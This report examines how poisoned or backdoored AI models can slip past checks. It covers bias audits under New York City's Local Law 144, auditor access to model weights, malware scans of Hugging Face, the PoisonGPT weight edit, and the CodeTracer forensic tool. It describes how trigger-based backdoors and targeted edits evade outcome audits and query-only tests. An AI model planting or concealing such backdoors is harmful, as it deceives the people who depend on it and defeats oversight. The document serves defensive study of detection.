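If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median instead of the selection rate. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb used by US regulators, an impact ratio below 0.8 suggests that a selection procedure disadvantages a group. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer may keep using a tool with a low ratio as long as it publishes the figure.

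The auditor can do all this with a table of past decisions, without querying the tool. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the law does not specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone, the whole hiring process or some part of that process.

| Framework | What the examiner looks at | Training data | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, internal control | The provider's documents, reviewed by the provider | Whatever the provider holds | Whatever the provider holds |
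| EU AI Act, notified body | Documents and quality management | Where relevant | As a last resort |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Policies, risk assessments, records | Not required | Not required |
| NIST's taxonomy | Nothing, as it is voluntary guidance | – | – |
| Local Law 144 | Outcome statistics by sex and race | Not required | Not required |

### What tampering does to an impact ratio

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for jobs, and a hiring tool selects 400 from the first group and 360 from the second. The selection rates are 40% and 36%, so the second group's impact ratio is 0.90. Now suppose the tool has a backdoor, and five people in the second group who would otherwise have failed use the trigger to get selected. The second group's selection rate rises to 36.5% and its impact ratio to about 0.91.

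The ratio varies far more than this by chance. With groups of this size, a 95% confidence interval around 0.90 runs from about 0.80 to 1.01. Even if every clean tool had a true ratio of exactly 0.90, an auditor who used impact ratios to tell backdoored tools from clean ones would get an ROC-AUC of about 0.57.

The tampering can also make the tool look fairer. If 40 people in the second group used the trigger, the impact ratio would rise to a perfect 1.00. If 40 people in the first group and 36 in the second used it, the ratio would stay at 0.90 despite 76 corrupt decisions.

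A bias audit is more likely to flag a poisoned tool if the attacker targets a whole group. If poisoned training data made the tool turn down another 60 people in the second group, that group's selection rate would fall to 30% and its impact ratio to 0.75, below the four-fifths threshold. The auditor still wouldn't know the cause, because a tool trained on accurate records of biased hiring could produce the same figure.

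### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues collected every Local Law 144 audit they could find between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. Each audit covered one tool used for one kind of position. Only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies had published an audit, although an industry report found that more than 98% of them use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated or AI features.

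About 75% of the reports used historical data, meaning records of decisions the tool had made about real candidates. Another 16% used test data, which the law permits when there are too few historical records. For the remaining 9%, the researchers could not tell which kind was used. Some test data had no connection with the tool's behaviour. In at least one audit, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so a backdoored tool would get the same result as a clean one. In another, the test data gave every group the same selection rate.

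Historical data could at least include decisions affected by a trigger. But employers that use the same tool may pool their records, so an employer can publish an audit that contains little or none of its own data. Pooling would also dilute any sign of tampering at one company. If ten employers with groups of 1,000 pooled their records, five altered decisions at one of them would raise the impact ratio in the earlier example by only about 0.001.

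Many reports also left out basic facts. In 86% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find when the employer first used the tool, and in 62% they could not find which position it was used for. They also had trouble comparing audits from different years, because without a version number they could not tell whether the tool had changed. The missing version number also matters for tampering, because a reader cannot be sure that the audited model is the one now in use.

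In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated what would happen if all x applicants with missing information belonged to one group:

selected / (applied + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applied + x)

In the example above, suppose the race of another 200 applicants is unknown. If all of them belong to the second group, its selection rate could be from 30% to about 47%, and its impact ratio from 0.75 to 1.17. On this assumption, 70% of the impact ratios in the published audits could be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all come from one group. If these applicants are instead distributed like the others, the share falls to 28%. Either way, incomplete records can affect the statistic far more than a few bought decisions would.

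Auditors also calculated impact ratios differently. An impact ratio divides a group's selection rate by the highest selection rate, so it cannot exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits contained at least one that did. Auditors had evidently chosen different groups for comparison.

Companies sometimes claimed much more than such audits can support. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias, but the public version apparently did not include the number of applicants in each group. Another company's audits listed whether a tool had "passed" various standards, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published failures.

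### Missing reports

The published audits may also have more favourable results than the unpublished ones. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports (5%) and 13 notices to candidates (3%). The 267 employers with open jobs in New York City accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices. Most of the sampled employers had hired Cornell University graduates, so the rates may differ elsewhere in the job market.

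The study does not show how many of the 95% of employers without a published report broke the law. The law covers a tool only if it replaces or substantially assists human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Two companies could use the same model and correctly reach different conclusions because they give different weight to its output. An employer without a published report might not use such a tool, might consider its tool exempt, or might have an audit that it chose not to publish. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether a missing report is a violation. Of the 26 employers that answered their enquiry, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

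Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in these reports were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues examined a larger collection and found at least one such ratio in 53% of audits. These findings can be consistent, because the 386 ratios came from 13 reports, or about 30 per report. If 2.3% of ratios were low at random, about half of reports with 30 ratios would contain at least one low ratio.

Wright and colleagues suspect that employers withhold unfavourable audits because publishing one could help someone sue them for discrimination. They know of one employer that removed a report with ratios below 0.8, though they could not establish why. In a companion study, several auditors told interviewers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The law's penalties may be too small to persuade employers to publish, since a fine of up to $1,500 a day comes to at most $547,500 a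 year, while a discrimination case could cost far more.

### What auditors told researchers

In the companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners between July and December 2023. They had sent 42 invitations, and some firms that had published audits did not take part, so the interviews give examples of problems but do not show how common they are.

Obtaining data was one of the main difficulties. The law places duties on employers, but the vendors that build the tools often hold the records. Vendors were reluctant to release data they regarded as sensitive or proprietary, and confidentiality agreements sometimes hindered access. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get the necessary records. A search for poisoning would require training data or weights, which vendors would probably be even less willing to release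 than outcome statistics.

The same auditor warned that the city gave almost no guidance on how to sample the data, so a dishonest auditor could easily choose records that gave excellent results. Some auditors guessed applicants' sex or race from their names, although the rules forbid it. One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split because the national population is roughly half male and half female.

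The interviewees also disagreed about what an auditor is. Some calculated the required ratios, some prepared companies for an audit, some advised them on how to improve their results, and some certified that others had done an audit properly. Several thought working closely with a client made audits better, while others held that an independent auditor should not give advice. Some early audits were done by another department of the same employer because it was considered independent. In a case of deliberate tampering, such a department might depend on the people it should be checking.

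### The Comptroller's review of enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief financial officer, published an audit of how New York City enforces Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the audit found enforcement "ineffective". Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* gives a fuller account. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected and so has a commercial interest in stricter enforcement.

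The review covered July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, examined records and made test calls to the city's telephone complaint line. Most of the calls never reached the department responsible for the law, and one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and rarely looked for violations itself, so misdirected calls deprived it of cases.

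The review also examined the department's own check of 32 companies. The department had found few violations, but the Comptroller's staff identified 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and publication. Timko and Schmidt do not say how many companies were involved. All 32 companies had published audits, so the check could not detect employers that should have published one but didn't.

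The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread violations and that it had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to consult the city's technology office, use demonstrations of the tools and review their documentation. It declined to search for violations beyond complaints or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. Inspectors might learn more from demonstrations than from a table of outcomes, but they would find a backdoor only if someone happened to enter the trigger.

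This evidence concerns audits that are missing, selective or poorly done, and none of it shows that a poisoned model passed an audit. The studies of Local Law 144 did not give auditors any models with known backdoors, so they provide no detection rate. To measure one, researchers would have to give compliance auditors a mix of poisoned and clean models without saying which were which, as in the audit exercises.

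### The argument over auditors' access

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need more than the ability to query a model. Auditors can find faults by querying, but they cannot rule them out with a finite number of queries. Queries also test the whole system rather than the model alone, so if the provider filters the model's outputs, an auditor cannot tell whether a harmless answer comes from the model or the filter. A backdoor could then go undetected in the audit and reappear when a customer runs the same model without the filter.

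Auditors with access to a model's internals can alter its activations directly and look for a change that produces the unwanted behaviour. They can do this without first finding the words that would cause the change, the step that makes trigger inversion so hard for text. Casper and colleagues suggest that such methods could help with failures that are hard to find through inputs, including backdoors, though research on them is still early.

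Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see the training data, documents and the results of the developer's own tests, which would help them decide where to look. The audit exercises support access to the data more clearly than access to the weights, though a buyer who has only the finished model may have to rely on scanning its weights.

Developers object that deeper access could expose trade secrets and that people could misuse leaked weights to harm the public. Some also question whether auditors need such access. While lobbying the EU over the AI Act in 2021, Google claimed there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. For backdoors, it is also hard to reconcile with the theorem by Goldwasser and colleagues, which shows that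 no efficient test based on queries can detect certain backdoors.

The concern about leaks is more serious. Auditors would not need to copy the weights to reconstruct them, because some intermediate results, such as the product of the weights and a neuron's activation, may reveal enough to work them out. Casper and colleagues propose that developers and auditors have a way to settle disputes over individual requests. They also describe three kinds of safeguard:

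- Auditors can run their tests remotely without being able to copy the weights, as described earlier. In one version, they first develop the tests on a mock model and mock data, and then submit them to run on the real ones.
- Auditors can work in a secure room on the developer's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries, inspects nuclear facilities on site.
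- Contracts and laws can impose confidentiality and forbid conflicts of interest, as they do for financial auditors.

They argue that, with these measures, auditors need not pose a greater risk than existing staff. Employees may even pose a greater risk than auditors, because rival companies regularly try to recruit them.

These safeguards protect the developer from a careless auditor, but an auditor who suspects poisoning must also consider that the developer may be dishonest. Tests on the developer's servers or in a secure room are useful only if the auditor can confirm that the tested model is the one customers use. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that no one has yet designed an interface flexible, comprehensive and secure enough for a rigorous audit. They say that developers have strong incentives to limit access unless the law requires them to provide it.

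### Proposals for graded assurance

Two audits can be called "independent" even if one team spent a week querying a model and the other spent months with its weights and training data. Casper and colleagues therefore conclude that audit reports should state what access the auditors had and which methods they used. Without this information, a reader cannot tell whether an audit found no backdoor because the model had none or because the auditors lacked the access or methods to find one.

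Proposals from 2026 would turn such information into grades. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests four assurance levels, from a time-limited audit of a particular system up to continuous verification meant to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditors. The three access levels in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* could similarly show what the auditors were able to examine.

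A grade would be most useful to the bank if the auditors stated which checks for poisoning they had made and whether they had confirmed that the bank received the model they audited.

A grade of this kind describes how thoroughly auditors were able to look, and a more thorough audit should find more. Researchers could measure how much more by testing auditors at each level on the same set of poisoned and clean models.

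## Reports from model repositories and deployed systems

Outside the laboratory, the most systematic search for tampered models takes place on Hugging Face, a public website where anyone can upload or download AI models. Security companies scan the uploaded files and regularly report models whose files contain harmful code, which is a different problem from a backdoor in the weights.

### Harmful code and learned behaviour

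Pickle, a file format from the Python programming language, stores a model as a list of instructions for rebuilding it. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *DITTO* that these instructions can import and run other functions on the user's computer. Opening a malicious pickle file can therefore give an attacker control of the computer before the model processes any input. Formats such as Safetensors store only data, so they are much safer to open.

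A learned backdoor doesn't need malicious code in the model file. If the bank's classifier approves every application that contains 417 and 883, the backdoor is in its ordinary weights. Saving the classifier as a Safetensors file would protect the bank's computers from such code but leave the backdoor intact. A file whose weights have no backdoor can still contain a program that steals passwords.

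Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* presents the site's scanners as protection against formats that can run code. Security company Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* calls static code analysis ill-suited to finding backdoors introduced during training. Some file scanners do look for "architectural backdoors", which can also change a model's answers. An attacker builds these into the sequence of operations the network performs, so a scanner can look for them in the file's description of the network.

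Commentators sometimes confuse malicious code in model files with data poisoning. The security company JFrog found a set of models whose files contained harmful code, but it found no evidence that anyone had altered training data. Curry's *Data poisoning attacks* presents these models as a case of data poisoning.

### Scans of public repositories

In 2024, JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* reported around 100 models with harmful payloads. JFrog had excluded false positives, but it also observed that most "malicious" payloads on Hugging Face were researchers' attempts to show that code could run, for example by opening the calculator.

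One model was more worrying because it gave a remote machine control of the user's computer. Researchers may have made this model too. The remote machine's address belonged to a South Korean research network, and a nearly identical model's page told people not to download it. JFrog let the code connect from a decoy computer, but nobody sent any commands before the connection ended a day later.

The latest count, in JFrog's *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026), is 495 malicious models. Users uploaded about 1.4 million new models to Hugging Face in 2025, so if all 495 were among them, about one in 2,800 was malicious. The rise from 100 to 495 does not show that attacks became more common, because both the number of models and JFrog's scanning methods changed between the two counts.

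Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports that by April 2025 the company's scanner had examined 4.47 million model versions and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. That is about a hundred times JFrog's later count, probably in large part because Protect AI treats any ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe, whatever its purpose.

Most alarms on Hugging Face appear to be false. JFrog (2025) analysed all models the site had marked "unsafe" because of pickle scanning and concluded that more than 96% of these warnings were wrong. Scanners had also marked over 28,000 models as "suspicious", including a legitimate one with three million downloads a month. JFrog sells a competing scanner and so benefits from such figures, but independent researchers have since found the same problem.

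Qin and colleagues examined repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 that had more than 1,000 downloads a month. Hugging Face had scan results for 8,859 of their pickle files and had labelled 21 of these "unsafe" and about a third "caution". The researchers inspected the 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found them all harmless. This is compatible with JFrog's estimate, because if 4% of such warnings were genuine, a sample of 21 would contain no genuine ones about 42% of the time. Malicious files may also be more common in less popular repositories, which the study excluded.

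Qin and colleagues then ran three existing scanners on these 21 files, on 685 others that they had also checked by hand, and on nine test attacks.

| Scanner | Files it could scan | Harmless files it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 69.8% | 4.2% |
| PickleScan | 97.5% | 25.4% |
| Fickling | 98.3% | 99.6% |

ModelScan's false positive rate appears lowest, but it covers only the files the scanner could read. These tools raise false alarms mainly because they flag a file based on the names of the functions it imports. One such function, getattr, looks up part of a program by name. An attacker can use it to reach a dangerous command, but a popular family of image-recognition models uses it for ordinary loading.

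Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, traces how a file uses each function and has a language model judge whether that use is legitimate. In a test on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, it flagged every malicious file and 0.7% of the harmless ones. Its developers also assembled the test set, so others need to confirm these results.

Scanners also miss malicious files. None of the three existing tools could read seven test files that earlier researchers had designed to evade them. When Hugging Face added JFrog's scanner to its others, JFrog (2025) announced that its scanner had identified 25 malicious models that the others had all missed.

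A popular repository still needs to be checked. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* reports that in May 2026, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer documented another case of harmful code, in a repository that had reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list while carrying a program that launched data-stealing software.

### PoisonGPT

In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin of the company Mithril Security describe how, in 2023, they edited the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI. The edited model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon, but its other knowledge was largely unchanged. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", with one letter missing.

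The edited model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark about hateful language, differed from the original's by only 0.1%. This is weak evidence that the edit was hard to detect, because ToxiGen does not test knowledge of space travel. A single question about the moon landing would have exposed the edit, but a tester would have had to know to check that fact. Someone with both models' files could have compared the weights and seen that they differed, but would not have learned what the change did.

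PoisonGPT was a demonstration rather than an attack. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, its page carried a notice that the page did not belong to the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only. Mithril had not told Hugging Face about the upload beforehand, and Huynh later described the model as "mostly an educational example with little impact". Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril publicly announced what it had done, so the case is no evidence that any check would have found the model. Mithril was also promoting a product for certifying where models come from.

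Nobody poisoned any training data in this case, because the editors changed the weights directly.

### Confirmed cases and suspicions

To confirm that someone poisoned a deployed model, an investigator has to reproduce the suspicious behaviour and show that somebody planted it on purpose. Evidence of intent might be doctored training records, a log of changes to the weights or a confession. Without such evidence, the behaviour could be a natural trojan or the result of a mistake, like the data error in AuditBench.

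None of the cases described here is a confirmed instance of an attacker poisoning the weights or training data of a deployed system. JFrog and HiddenLayer found code rather than poisoned weights or data, and PoisonGPT's makers disclosed their own edit to the model. A file scanner's "suspicious" label does not indicate poisoning, because the scanner has not examined what the model learned. Defenders therefore cannot use these reports to determine which check is most likely to find a learned backdoor in a deployed system, or how long one might go unnoticed.

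### From a harmful answer to the training data

If a deployed model does produce something harmful, its developer will want to know which training examples were responsible. *CodeTracer* does this for models that complete programmers' code. As Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, describe it, the tool needs only the fine-tuning data and one reported incident, consisting of a prompt and the harmful code that the model wrote. It works in three stages:

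1. A language model, by default GPT-4.1, summarises the unsafe behaviour as a "fingerprint" that leaves out superficial details such as the names of variables.
2. A search program divides each training file into functions, compares them with the harmful code and keeps the 500 files with the closest match.
3. The language model compares each of these files with the fingerprint and decides whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour.

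Dividing the files matters because the harmful part may be a few lines in a long file. The second stage scores each file by its most similar function, so harmless code in other functions does not hide the match.

The main tests covered eight published attacks and three kinds of unsafe code, such as web requests that don't check a server's identity. Gao and colleagues mixed 20 poisoned files, or 140 for one attack, with 80,000 clean ones. They report a false negative rate below 0.03, but it reached 0.03 in two of the 24 combinations, which for 20 poisoned files means missing less than one on average. The ten rival methods missed at least 17% of poisoned files and often more than 80%, but several were designed for other tasks, such as tracing errors in systems that look up documents.

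Removing the files that CodeTracer identified lowered the attacks' success rate from between 17% and 89% to 3% or less. An investigation took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33. The tool remained accurate with eight million clean files. In tests against two attackers who knew how it worked, it missed only a few percent of the poisoned files.

CodeTracer wrongly flagged between 25 and 72 of the 80,000 clean files, a false positive rate of less than 0.1%. But the language model in the third stage checks only 500 files for each incident, so the rate for one incident could not exceed about 0.6% even if the model flagged all of them. For attacks with 20 poisoned files, only about 22% to 44% of the flagged files were poisoned. A developer could delete 72 clean files with little harm, but someone trying to find out who planted the poison would be investigating mostly clean files.

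Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* cautions that the three unsafe patterns are common in ordinary code, so a low false positive rate means little unless the clean files include code that resembles the poison. Gao and colleagues drew their clean files at random from popular Python projects, and few may have contained the relevant pattern. A company whose data include thousands of accidentally unsafe examples could get many more false alarms. Some of those files might still be worth removing, since a model can learn insecure coding from them too.

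Help Net Security also points out that GPT-4.1 both writes the fingerprint and judges the candidates. Gao and colleagues partly answer this concern with similarly strong results from other language models, including Meta's Llama 3.1, on one of the three kinds of unsafe code.

CodeTracer depends on honest incident reports. Someone could invent a harmful completion to cast suspicion on innocent contributors, so Gao and colleagues suggest that a person review reports before an investigation. The tool also depends on two assumptions that it cannot verify, that the poison is in the fine-tuning data and that the harmful completion came from a backdoor.

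Gao and colleagues tested the method only on code, so it might not help a hospital trace a false medical claim. The search also can begin only after somebody has noticed a harmful answer.

### Why few known cases do not show that poisoning is rare

The number of publicly known cases depends on several things besides the number of poisoned models:

known cases = poisoned models × share examined × detection rate × share disclosed

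Suppose 1,000 deployed models had learned backdoors, experts properly examined 1% of these models and found the backdoor in half of those they examined, and companies disclosed one in five of the backdoors found. The public would hear of one case on average. The average would be the same if there were 100 poisoned models and experts examined 10% of them.

None of these shares is known for real models. Detection rates, including those of Microsoft's scanner for learned backdoors, come from laboratory tests on backdoors that researchers planted. Disclosure is largely voluntary, and a company that finds a backdoor in its product has commercial reasons to keep quiet.

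The number of models that have been properly examined is also unknown. In a survey of 1,508 software professionals conducted for JFrog, 53% of organisations ran AI models themselves in some form and 97% claimed to have certified model governance. JFrog doubts the 97% figure because of the malicious models it has found, and a claim of certified governance is not evidence that anyone checked the models' learned behaviour.

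Even a large search that found no poisoned models would leave considerable uncertainty about how common they are. If a scanner with a 50% detection rate found none in 10,000 randomly chosen models, up to 0.06% of models could still be poisoned, at the 95% confidence level. That would be about 840 of 1.4 million new models.

Learned backdoors may nevertheless be rarer than harmful code now. Code can give an attacker control of a computer as soon as someone opens the file, whereas a learned backdoor is useful only if someone deploys the model where the attacker can benefit from it. But this advantage depends on formats that can run code, such as pickle, which Qin and colleagues found in only 9.3% of the popular new repositories they studied. As safer formats replace pickle, attackers will have more reason to tamper with what a model learns.
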